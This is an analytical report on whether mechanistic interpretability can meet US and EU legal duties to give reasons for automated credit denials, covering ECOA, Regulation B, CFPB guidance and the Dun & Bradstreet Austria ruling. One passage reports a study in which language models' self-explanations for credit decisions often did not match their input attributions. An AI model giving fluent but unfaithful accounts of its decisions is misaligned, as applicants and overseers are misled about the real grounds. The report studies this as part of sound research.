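# Can Mechanistic Explanations Satisfy Legal Duties to State Reasons for Automated Decisions?

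## Credit denials, scoring models and the methods that explain them

A lender in the United States that denies an application for credit, or worsens the terms of an account, must give the person an adverse action notice stating what it decided and why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles the applicant to the specific principal reasons, meaning the main factors behind the decision. A factor is an input to the lender's credit model, or a group of related inputs, such as the share of available credit that the applicant already uses. For decades lenders have met the duty to give reasons with reason codes, which are standard phrases each tied to one or more inputs. The lender prints the few that mattered most.

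That practice developed around models that a trained person could read line by line, which is not possible with many newer models. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to recover the steps by which such a model computed its output, and at first glance this is what a rejected applicant wants to know. Duties to give reasons also cover other automated decisions, such as those in public administration, but consumer credit has decades of practice in turning a model's output into words.

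### From application to notice

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes in detail how a denial comes about. The nonprofit research group drew it up in discussions with Citibank, JP Morgan Chase and other large banks. One example is an invented applicant who has fallen behind on several credit cards in the past 90 days, owes about $124,000 in unsecured debt, has used 101 percent of the available revolving credit and went bankrupt once in the last five years.

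The lender adds a credit report to the application form, and its software uses both to calculate the factors: payment history, the share of available credit in use, the age and mix of accounts, and the number of new accounts. Some lenders also apply fixed rules. FinRegLab mentions lenders that reject everyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years. If this applicant's bankruptcy is that recent, such a lender will deny the application whatever the score, and the notice must name the bankruptcy.

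Otherwise the model turns the factors into a score, which ranks applicants by how likely they are to default within a certain period. The two best-known American scores, FICO and VantageScore, run from 300 to 850, with higher scores indicating lower risk. The lender then sets cutoffs to turn scores into decisions. In FinRegLab's example, the lender approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600 and looks more closely at the rest. An applicant who scored 580 would be denied, possibly without anyone looking at the file. At 620, the file might go to a loan officer, who could reject it for their own reasons.

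The lender then notifies the applicant under detailed rules that are the responsibility of a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on the notice rule, the lender must report its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and the reasons must come from whichever part of the process the applicant failed. The regulation includes a sample form, reprinted by the website CustomsMobile, with spaces for the date, the applicant's name and address, the credit requested, the action taken and the principal reasons. For FinRegLab's applicant, the reasons would be four short phrases about late card payments, heavy use of available credit, large unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy.

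### What produces the score

The most familiar kind of model is the points-based scorecard. It sorts each factor into bands and gives each band a number of points, so that an applicant who uses little of their credit might earn 60 points and one who has used all of it might earn 10 (the figures are invented). The score is the sum. Developers usually get the points from logistic regression, a statistical method that fits the equation

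log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

to the records of past borrowers. Here p is the probability of default, each x is a factor and each b is the weight on it. The weights are the same for everyone who goes through the same scorecard, so anyone holding it can read off what each factor cost this applicant. Even so, it is less transparent than it looks. As FinRegLab points out, a developer may choose one or two out of several nearly identical measures of card limits, without really knowing what risk each one captures, and the documentation generally does not cover what was left out.

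Gradient-boosted models instead make predictions by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of if-then questions, such as whether the applicant has been bankrupt recently and, if so, how much they owe. The training procedure builds one tree, measures its errors, builds a second to correct them, and continues, sometimes for thousands of trees. Such a model can learn that a missed payment on a card the borrower rarely uses is a weaker warning than one on a card in constant use. It can also learn that people who use a moderate share of their available credit are less risky than those who use almost none or nearly all of it. As a result, a late payment no longer has one fixed weight. Its effect on the score depends on the rest of the file and is spread over many trees.

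A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple numerical units, that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It can take a written application and reply with a decision. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested this in an experiment at the Bank of England. They gave Gemma-3, an open model from Google, invented mortgage applications with a name, credit score, income, location and loan size, and allowed only two replies, "A" for approve and "B" for deny. The model computes a number for each letter and replies with the letter that has the larger number. These numbers come from 48 layers of arithmetic, and nobody has assigned points to any item in the application.

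Lenders today mostly use scorecards and tree-based models. FinRegLab reports that logistic regression is widely used, that tree-based models are a common choice among lenders that have moved on from it, and that some lenders use neural networks. FinRegLab leaves generative AI out of its framework because banks do not widely use it for credit decisions, believing they cannot manage the risks effectively. This account reflects large banks that build their own models, and other lenders may be less cautious. Tripathy and Buckmann likewise say that language models are not standard as standalone credit risk models. They see more promise in hybrids, where a language model extracts information from free text for a conventional model to use.

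Accuracy is part of the explanation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reviews a decade of comparisons and reports that groups of decision trees beat neural networks on typical credit data, and beat logistic regression by a material but not overwhelming margin. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 twelve worked examples and asked it to judge 2,000 credit-card clients. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking by risk, it scored 0.72, logistic regression scored 0.73, and a random forest, an older kind of tree model, scored 0.79. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the conventional models had learned from 24,000 records and the language model ran with its extended reasoning switched off. Adding the forest's estimate to the prompt raised the language model's score to 0.78. These results suggest that on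 ordinary tables of credit data, a lender would gain little in ranking by replacing the forest.

A few lenders have begun to use the transformer, the network design behind language models, in models that are not chatbots. Nubank (2026), a Brazilian digital bank, says that its nuFormer model is live in its largest credit segment in Brazil. According to the bank, the model learns from raw transaction records and engineers can then adapt it to credit scoring. PYMNTS's *EXCLUSIVE: Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that the US instalment lender Affirm uses a transformer-based model at shop checkouts, and that the model approves some people whom the company's earlier models would have declined. In business lending, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score borrowers and draft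 loan memos, often without updating their rules.

### Ways of explaining one denial

Input attribution divides a model's score among its factors without describing the model's inner steps. It requires a reference applicant for comparison, who may be a real person or a constructed average, often taken from people the lender approved. Lenders with complex models increasingly use Shapley values, which average a factor's share of the score difference over all the orders in which the factors could be changed. An input attribution for FinRegLab's applicant would assign the largest part of the gap between this score and those of approved borrowers to recent late payments on cards.

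A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the result. For example, the applicant would have cleared the cutoff with no late card payments in the past 90 days. If the applicant can make the change, the explanation offers recourse. A bankruptcy stays on a credit report for years, so a counterfactual that removes it may be true but of no practical use.

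A mechanistic explanation accounts for a model's output by the internal features and circuits that produced it. An internal feature is a pattern of activity inside a neural network that researchers take to represent one concept. A circuit is a set of connected parts said to carry out a particular behaviour. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, connects this work to a tradition in the philosophy of science, strong in biology and neuroscience, in which investigators explain a behaviour by finding the parts of a system, working out what each one does, and showing how their organisation produces the behaviour. A mechanistic explanation of the same denial might be that the late payments and the credit cards at their limit together activated an internal feature for financial distress, and that a circuit in the later layers turned this signal into the answer "deny".

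Two models could return the same score for every possible application but compute it in different ways. Shapley values calculated with the same reference applicants would be identical for both models, and so would any counterfactual, because these methods depend only on inputs and outputs. The mechanistic explanations would differ, and much of the dispute is about whether that difference matters to a duty to state reasons.

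The search for internal features and circuits is suited to neural networks, including language models and transformers like Nubank's and Affirm's. A scorecard works by adding points, so its mechanism is already visible. Boosted trees have no layers of learned concepts to decode, and every split can be inspected, though reading them all is tedious.

The easiest way to get reasons from a language model is to ask for them. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three open models on loans from the lending platform LendingClub, comparing each model's explanations with its input attributions. The two often did not match. The models were small, and the attributions were rough estimates, each based on only four random orderings of the 21 factors. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a fluent explanation is faithful, meaning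 that it accurately represents how the model behaved on that input. Mechanistic methods might make it possible to check such an explanation against the model's computation.

### An argument in four premises

The case for writing adverse action notices from mechanistic explanations runs as follows.

1. The duty to state reasons requires the actual grounds of the decision.
2. For an automated decision, these grounds are facts about how the model turned this application into this result.
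3. Mechanistic methods can identify those facts reliably.
4. Those facts will go into short, specific reasons that serve the applicant.

If all four hold, mechanistic explanations can satisfy the duty. A lender may not need them, though, since a cheaper method might satisfy the duty equally well.

The law might not require lenders to state the actual grounds for a denial. It might accept a sound justification that the lender composed afterwards, or the result of any recognised calculation. A lender could then comply fully without knowing anything about how its model works internally, and mechanistic accuracy would be optional. The CFPB's commentary offers some support for both this reading and a stricter one. The reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose among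 several methods of selecting the reasons.

The grounds may also lie partly outside the model. Lenders move their cutoffs as the economy changes, so the same application with the same score can be approved one year and denied the next, with no change to the model. A fixed rule about bankruptcies or a loan officer's judgement may have decided the case. Even a perfect account of the network would then give only part of the reason for the denial, or none of it. One could object more narrowly that the grounds are facts about the model, but only about which inputs moved the score. On that view, input attribution and mechanistic explanation are competing ways to identify those inputs, and the model's inner steps matter only as evidence.

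Unreliable methods would do a different kind of damage, because lenders would be giving applicants false reasons that look scientific. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment shows how hard it can be to identify what counted in a decision. Gemma-3 treated applications with Black-associated and White-associated names alike in its decisions, but its internal activity for the two groups drew further apart through most of the layers. When the researchers added that difference back into the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all of the decisions in one direction. A notice has to name what counted, but they could not trace the difference to specific internal features using sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's activity into such features. The result covers only one tool and one unusually diffuse kind of signal, so it does not defeat the premise.

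Finally, a mechanistic explanation might be correct and still not fit on the notice form. According to FinRegLab, the notice is meant to discourage discrimination, let people catch errors in their records, and teach them how their finances affect their access to credit. Someone whose file wrongly shows a defaulted student loan needs to see the words "student loan", which a diagram of several hundred internal features will not supply. A lender could translate the diagram back into reason codes, but it might end up with the same four phrases that an input attribution would have produced with much less effort. In that case, the readers of the mechanistic work would be the lender's model validators and regulators, who are not limited to four phrases.

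## What US credit law requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant

The texts that govern a US adverse action notice differ in legal force. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a statute, which only Congress can change. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also binds lenders, and the CFPB can amend it only through rulemaking. The CFPB's official comments on the regulation rank below it, but the Act protects a lender that follows them in good faith, so lenders have good reason to treat them almost as law. Circulars, bulletins and speeches are guidance on how an agency reads the law or what its examiners will look at, and the agency can withdraw them fairly easily.

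### The Act and Regulation B

The original Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added the duty to give reasons two years later, when it extended the ban to race, religion, national origin and other grounds. The U.S. Congress' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) puts the ban and the duty in one section, headed "Prohibited discrimination; reasons for adverse action". According to a summary of the bill in the files of the Ford Library (1976), lenders would have to answer an application within 30 days and give specific reasons for a refusal if the applicant requested them.

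A lender may send its reasons with the denial, or it may tell applicants that they have 60 days to request a statement of reasons, which it must then supply within 30 days. A lender that acted on no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give the reasons orally. Applicants are entitled to reasons for any "adverse action", which the statutory text on govinfo defines to include denying or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend substantially the amount requested. Someone who applies for $10,000 and is offered $4,000 is therefore entitled to reasons, unless they accept the smaller loan.

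Under the U.S. Code (2020), a statement of reasons is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The statute does not define "specific" or exempt any kind of technology, so the same requirement applies to a loan officer's judgment and a neural network's output.

The CFPB circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) quotes the main provisions that Regulation B adds. A lender's statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the principal reasons for the denial. It is not enough to say that the decision followed the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. This rules out the shortest truthful explanation of many automated denials. If a lender rejects an applicant for scoring 580 when the cutoff is 600, the notice must state what lowered the score.

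### What the official comments add

The comments specify how much a lender must disclose about what produced a score. The basic rule is that the reasons must relate to and accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the model does not use length of employment, the notice cannot cite it, even if it would sound plausible to the applicant. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason just because a field was blank.

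The same rule applies to the sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. Under the comments on the form, which the CFPB also quoted, if the listed reasons are not the factors the lender used, the lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed" and should add or substitute its own reasons. A justification written afterwards, however sound, would break these rules unless it happened to match what the lender had used.

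For denials based on a credit score, the CFPB's commentary adds that the lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason. This applies even if the factor's connection with creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant", as with the commentary's example, the age of the applicant's car. A complex model is likely to find more such factors. If a model learned that people who apply at three in the morning default more often, and this was a main reason for a denial, the lender would have to give "time of application" as a reason, rather than substitute a more respectable one, or stop using that factor.

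A separate comment covers decisions made by people, which the regulation calls a judgmental system. The reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If a score falls in a grey band, where it neither approves nor rejects the applicant, and a loan officer then rejects them, the reasons must come from both stages. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and the officer then rejects them, the reasons must come only from the officer's assessment, even if the officer considered the same factors as the model.

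Language models fit this scheme badly. Regulation B counts a system as a statistically sound credit scoring system only if it was built from data on past applicants and the lender revalidates it periodically. Every other way of evaluating applicants is judgmental. A general-purpose language model not fitted to loan records, like Gemma-3 in the Bank of England experiment, would seem to count as judgmental. But for judgmental systems, the comment ties the reasons to what a person reviewed, and no person reviewed anything in that experiment. A lender in this position would presumably have to argue by analogy that the model's grounds stand in for the person's. The general rule about factors "actually considered" would still apply.

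Under another comment, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may cite "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Applicants can usually guess whether a value was too high or too low when the lender uses a traditional scorecard, but they may guess wrong when it uses a tree-based model that penalises both very low and very high use of available credit. A notice citing "use of available credit" would comply in either case, and an applicant who hardly uses their cards might conclude that they should use them even less.

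The comments allow more than one method for selecting the principal reasons from a score. They give two examples, both of which select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different lists of factors for the same denial, and either list would comply. The lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

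That wording presupposes that each factor has its own score, as it does on a scorecard. A boosted-tree model or a neural network has no separate points for each factor that the lender could compare with an average, so the lender has to rely on the permission to use another method. It then has no obvious benchmark for showing that the results are similar enough, and neither the regulation nor the comments explain how to test similarity.

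The law does not fix the number of reasons either, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This advice is easy to follow for most scorecards. It is harder to reconcile with the ban on leaving out a principal reason when a model's decision depends on dozens of factors of similar weight. The lender then has to decide which factors count as "principal", a word the texts do not define.

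### The separate duty to list key factors

Many notices contain a second list of reasons, required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the companies that collect and sell information about consumers and those who use it. A lender that relies on such information must say so. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries into the person's credit file. The statute defines key factors by their effect on that individual's score and requires lenders to list them in order of importance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require reasons to be listed in any particular order.

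The CFPB's commentary states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the denial, and that stating that the lender obtained a credit report does not satisfy it either. If the lender denied credit because the report showed unpaid debts, the notice has to cite those debts.

The lists differ because the key factors explain the credit score, while the principal reasons explain the lender's decision. For example, a bank might buy an applicant's FICO score and feed it into its own neural network together with two years of account transactions. The key factors behind the score might be a short credit history and high card balances, while the principal reasons for the bank's decision might include a fall in regular deposits. An applicant could reasonably find the two lists contradictory, though both may be correct. Even a complete mechanistic explanation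 of the bank's network would show the low FICO score only as an input, not why it was low, because another company's model calculated it.

The source of a piece of information can therefore matter as much as what the model did with it. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that rejects an applicant after reviewing their rental history. If the lender bought a consumer report, it must identify the company that supplied it. If the applicant provided the rent receipts, the lender has no such company to identify but must still state the principal reasons for the denial.

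### What the notices are for

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB traced the purposes of the notice duty to a 1976 Senate report and two appeals court decisions, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983) and *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004). The courts reasoned that knowing they must explain a decision discourages lenders from discriminating. The Senate report added that applicants who learn the reasons can try to improve their credit standing, and can correct the mistake if the lender relied on wrong or inadequate information. Congress also expected some benefit to competition among lenders, although this has received little attention in the debate about complex models.

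These purposes place different requirements on the stated reasons. Deterrence requires the lender to state even the grounds it would rather not disclose. It works partly by making the lender examine its own grounds before sending them to anyone. It also depends on comparing decisions, because a single letter that cites "length of residence" looks innocent. Only many letters, or the records behind them, could show that the factor mostly disadvantages one group.

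To educate applicants, a notice should use familiar phrases and focus on things they can change. A lender that put education first might lead with card balances, which the applicant can pay down, and leave out an old bankruptcy, which they can do nothing about. The comments forbid that omission if the bankruptcy was a principal reason for the rejection. Lenders have more room in borderline cases, because they may choose among methods of selecting reasons and could prefer one that tends to produce reasons applicants can act on.

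A notice needs more detail to expose errors than to educate applicants, and sometimes it needs different reasons altogether. For example, an applicant might score 595 where the cutoff is 600 (invented figures). Four accurate factors lowered the score by 40, 30, 20 and 12 points, and a debt that belongs to somebody else lowered it by 8. The debt ranks fifth, so a notice with four reasons omits it, even though correcting that entry would raise the score to 603 and reverse the decision. The notice is accurate and complete by the usual standard, but it fails the kind of applicant discussed in the Senate report. The credit report may reveal the error if the applicant requests a copy and reads it.

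Mechanistic explanations look most useful for deterrence. For that purpose, only the lender's staff and its regulators would have to understand them, and evidence from inside the model might help show whether it relies on something it should not. The explanations are much less useful to an applicant who wants to know which card to pay off first.

### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB issued two circulars on notices and complex models. Circular 2022-03 addressed lenders whose algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying why they denied an application. The CFPB said that the duty to give reasons applies whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. On the CFPB's reading, a lender may not use a complex model if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons.

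The passage of the circular most relevant to interpretability is a footnote on post-hoc explanation methods, which some lenders apply to a model after training it. Input attribution is the usual example. The CFPB wrote that such explanations approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which "may not be possible" with less interpretable models. Neither the regulation nor its comments explicitly require lenders to check an explanation against the model. The footnote does not specify how lenders should do this, and it does not mention internal features or circuits.

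In response to the circular, the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* advised lenders that buy models from outside developers to revise their contracts to include the right to vet those models. A lender without that right might be unable to find out which factors its model had scored.

Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and concerned the checklist on the sample form. The CFPB said that lenders using AI could not rely on the listed reasons if these did not specifically and accurately reflect the grounds for their decision. In one of its examples, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, and a notice citing insufficient income would probably not comply. In another, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of their spending behaviour. "Purchasing history" would probably be too general, and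 the lender would need to give more detail about the behaviour that led to the cut. This circular went further towards requiring detailed reasons than anything else the CFPB wrote on notices.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents (90 Fed. Reg. 20,084). This changed the law less than it may appear. Most of the 2022 circular quotes the Act, the regulation and the comments, all of which remain in place. A notice without specific reasons still violates the Act, and a lender would struggle to persuade a court that complexity excuses it, because the Act contains no such exception. Applicants can also sue under the Act, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the CFPB. The central point of the 2023 circular also remains, in the comment about ticking the closest box.

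The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how these rules apply to complex models. No federal text on notices now expressly requires a lender to validate its explanation method. The requirement is arguably implicit, since a lender that has never checked its method has no grounds for calling the reasons accurate. But a court would have to decide whether to accept that argument, and the CFPB no longer supports it.

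### The rule of April 2026

The CFPB's rule of April 2026, published at 91 Fed. Reg. 21620, changed the binding text of Regulation B. It removed the effects test, under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without good justification, even if nobody intended this. It also narrowed the rule against discouraging people from applying and put new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The ban on intentional discrimination and the duty to state reasons remain. The CFPB's commentary on § 1002.9 still includes every comment described above.

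The rule does affect what a notice can accomplish. While the effects test was in place, a pattern of denials citing the same odd factor could be the start of a case based on outcomes alone. Under the amended regulation, a claimant has to show that the lender treated people differently because of a protected characteristic, perhaps through a stand-in for it. (Other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, are separate.)

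This could make evidence from inside a model more valuable, or at least more contested. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, race-associated names had a detectable effect inside the model but not on its decisions, so there would have been little to object to under an effects test. It seems doubtful that a court would regard an association the network picked up in training as the lender's intention if the lender knew nothing about it, but less doubtful if the lender had found it and kept using the model.

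### Bank supervisors and Colorado

Bank supervisors said a lot about AI in the autumn of 2026 but little about denial notices. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), along with a framework to help its examiners review how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" here is mostly a new label for AI, taken from a recent executive order.

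The OCC's (2026) framework puts credit decisions first in its list of uses. Its six pillars are purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance, and giving customers reasons is not among them. Compliance and documentation are two of the sixteen components beneath the pillars, and an examiner could presumably review a bank's notices under either. A bank may classify the risk of its AI uses by their potential consequences, how much agency it gives the AI and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Under that approach, opacity alone does not put a credit model in a higher risk class, but the seriousness of a wrongful denial for the applicant may, if the bank counts that among the consequences.

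None of this binds banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework is aimed mainly at generative AI, such as language models, and at AI agents. Scorecards and tree-based models come under separate guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which the federal banking agencies revised in April and which excludes generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves.

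According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), an OCC report from earlier that year listed "lack of explainability" among the governance challenges of more advanced AI, alongside data poisoning and cybersecurity. In that setting, a bank needs explainability to manage its own risks, and it could satisfy its validators with material that no applicant would see.

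Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It also objected that the framework lets banks decide how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it could not explain a denial. The group had also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

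The criticism goes too far as an account of the law, because applicants already have a right to specific reasons, and a framework for examiners could neither add to that right nor remove it. It is fairer as a criticism of supervision. Rejected applicants would find it hard to enforce a right to accurate reasons, because they cannot see the model and so cannot tell whether the four phrases in the letter are wrong. Examiners can inspect the model, but the framework's main principles do not specifically call for this. The proposed independent audits would fill that gap more directly than a guaranteed explanation, which largely repeats the Act.

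Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a speech on AI in Milan on 16 November, *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). It was mostly about markets, cyberattacks and bank runs, but Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", and that the risk of AI reinforcing biases in consumer lending needs to be reduced. PYMNTS reported the same week that the Fed had warned about rent and employment records in underwriting, which can serve as proxies for unfair lending. Barr's speech creates no legal duties, and his remarks about explainability did not propose changing what notices contain.

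Colorado has gone further than any of these federal bodies. Its 2024 AI law covered decisions about lending, jobs, housing and other important matters. The original text would have required a company using a high-risk AI system to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including to what degree and in what manner the system contributed to it. "Manner" could be read as requiring something like a mechanism, though a company might also have complied by explaining that the system produced a score and a loan officer made the final choice. The legislature postponed the law and then amended it. The amended version, in effect from January 2027, appears to be less demanding on this point, requiring a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, which a lender could write without examining the model's internal workings.

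### Whether the duty reaches inside the model

The federal texts on notices do not require a lender to describe its model's internal steps. The statute requires the lender to give specific reasons, and the regulation requires the principal reasons. Under the comments, those reasons must relate to factors, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, which is what a circuit would explain. A lender may add such an explanation, but an applicant cannot require it.

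The first premise of the argument for mechanistic explanations, that the duty requires the actual grounds of the decision, therefore holds only in a restricted sense. Nearly every relevant comment uses the word "actual" or "actually", and a lender may not give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. But the law describes these grounds at the level of inputs, so two lenders whose models reached the same scores by different internal steps could send identical notices and both comply.

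If two permitted methods produce different lists of reasons for the same denial, it is hard to maintain that the law requires one true set. The comments are easier to reconcile if one separates which factors are eligible from how they are ranked. Whether the model scored the age of the car is a matter of fact, and a lender that gets it wrong has broken the rule. The comments allow some choice in deciding whether the age of the car mattered more than the length of residence, because the answer depends partly on whom the applicant is compared with. That freedom is small and well understood for a scorecard, but much larger for a model without separate scores for each factor. A lender using such a model may need better evidence about how it works, from internal analysis or elsewhere, even though none of that evidence will appear in the notice.

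The wording might reach further when a language model infers something that is not in any field of the application. Suppose an applicant writes a few sentences explaining a gap in their employment, and the model infers that the applicant is seriously ill and answers "deny" for that reason. "Employment history" is an accurate reason if a factor is an item in the file. But if the factor "actually considered" was the illness, "employment history" is only the closest box, and the comment on the sample form rules it out. Input attribution would identify the sentences about the gap but not what the model inferred from them. A lender could learn more by rewriting the sentences to attribute the gap to travel and checking whether the answer changed, or by looking for an internal feature that represents illness. The comments were written when a credit model could score only what its designers had given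 it, and they leave open whether this kind of inference counts as a factor.

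## Explanation and justification in European law and public administration

A US notice lists the factors that counted against an applicant. Whether those factors should have counted is mostly left to discrimination law. European law connects the two questions more closely. An explanation is an account of what produced a decision, and a justification is an argument that the decision was permissible, given the facts of the case and the rules that govern it.

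Suppose a bank in the EU uses a neural network trained on account transactions, and the network turns down a woman who wants €5,000 for a car. The bank's analysts find that her monthly payments to a cancer clinic activated an internal feature for serious illness, which raised her predicted risk of default, and that the bank would otherwise have approved the loan. If this account is correct, it fully explains the denial. But the denial is still unjustified, because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive excludes health data from assessments of creditworthiness, even if the prediction is accurate.

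A decision can also have a justification that doesn't explain why it was made. A loan officer who turns someone down out of personal dislike may later be able to show that the repayments exceeded the applicant's spare income. That would justify the denial, even though it was not why the officer denied the loan.

Mechanistic methods produce explanations. Whether they can satisfy a duty to state reasons therefore depends on which of the two the duty demands.

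### The phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, issued the main European ruling on explaining credit scores, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy.

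The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide this information. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it, but the court found that this was too little for her to understand how the score came about. The company supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough.

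CK challenged the city's decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the score the company had disclosed showed her to have very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. A court-appointed expert recommended giving her the data used, the formula, her value on each factor and the bands within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have had to list the scores it produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. For a simple scorecard, these disclosures would have revealed the whole calculation. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

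The Court of Justice first compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch version stresses usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Spanish importance, and the court treated these senses as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right, which is to help people use their GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and express their view of it. They cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Scholars had argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, since the phrase appears only in its non-binding preamble. The court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result.

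The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. The court found that providing a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step in the automated process is not enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. It added that a complicated process does not release the company from the duty to explain.

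A diagram of the circuits behind a denial would presumably fail in the same way if a lender simply sent it to the applicant. The court suggested that it might suffice to tell the person how far a change in their data would have altered the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can give without examining the model's internal workings. The word "mechanism" in the judgment should therefore not be read as requiring mechanistic interpretability.

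"Actually applied" is the more useful phrase for anyone making that demand. If the company had described one procedure to CK and used another, a clear description of the first would not satisfy the duty. The court said the company had to explain how it arrived at the assessment behind the refusal, and that the difference between that assessment and the result it gave her was part of the "logic involved". The duty therefore concerns the real process, as does the US rule on factors "actually considered".

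European law requires somewhat more than the US rule, under which a lender need not say how a factor counted. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used "and how". The press release is not binding, and the corresponding paragraph of the judgment does not include the words "and how", but an account of the procedure and principles could hardly leave out how the data were used.

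CK did not obtain a general right to check the explanation against the company's records. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. An explanation has less need to be brief when the regulator or court is reading it. A judge who suspects that a short explanation is false could appoint an expert to examine the model, and the expert's evidence might include the model's internal features and circuits.

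### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice widened it to cover a score from an outside agency if the lender draws strongly on that score. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the new Consumer Credit Directive sets a much lower threshold. Its right to an explanation applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the decision.

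Article 18(8) of the directive, in the final text published by the Council of the EU, gives the consumer the right to request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, "including on the logic and risks involved" in the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer may also put their own view to the lender and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The article describes all of this as a right to human intervention, so an automatic reply generated from the model would probably not be enough.

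The lender does not have to give its principal reasons in the rejection letter. Under Article 18(9), it must tell the consumer about the rejection and, where applicable, that the assessment relied on automated processing, that they have a right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. If it rejected the application because of what it found in a credit database, it must also disclose the result of the search, the details of the database and the categories of data it took into account.

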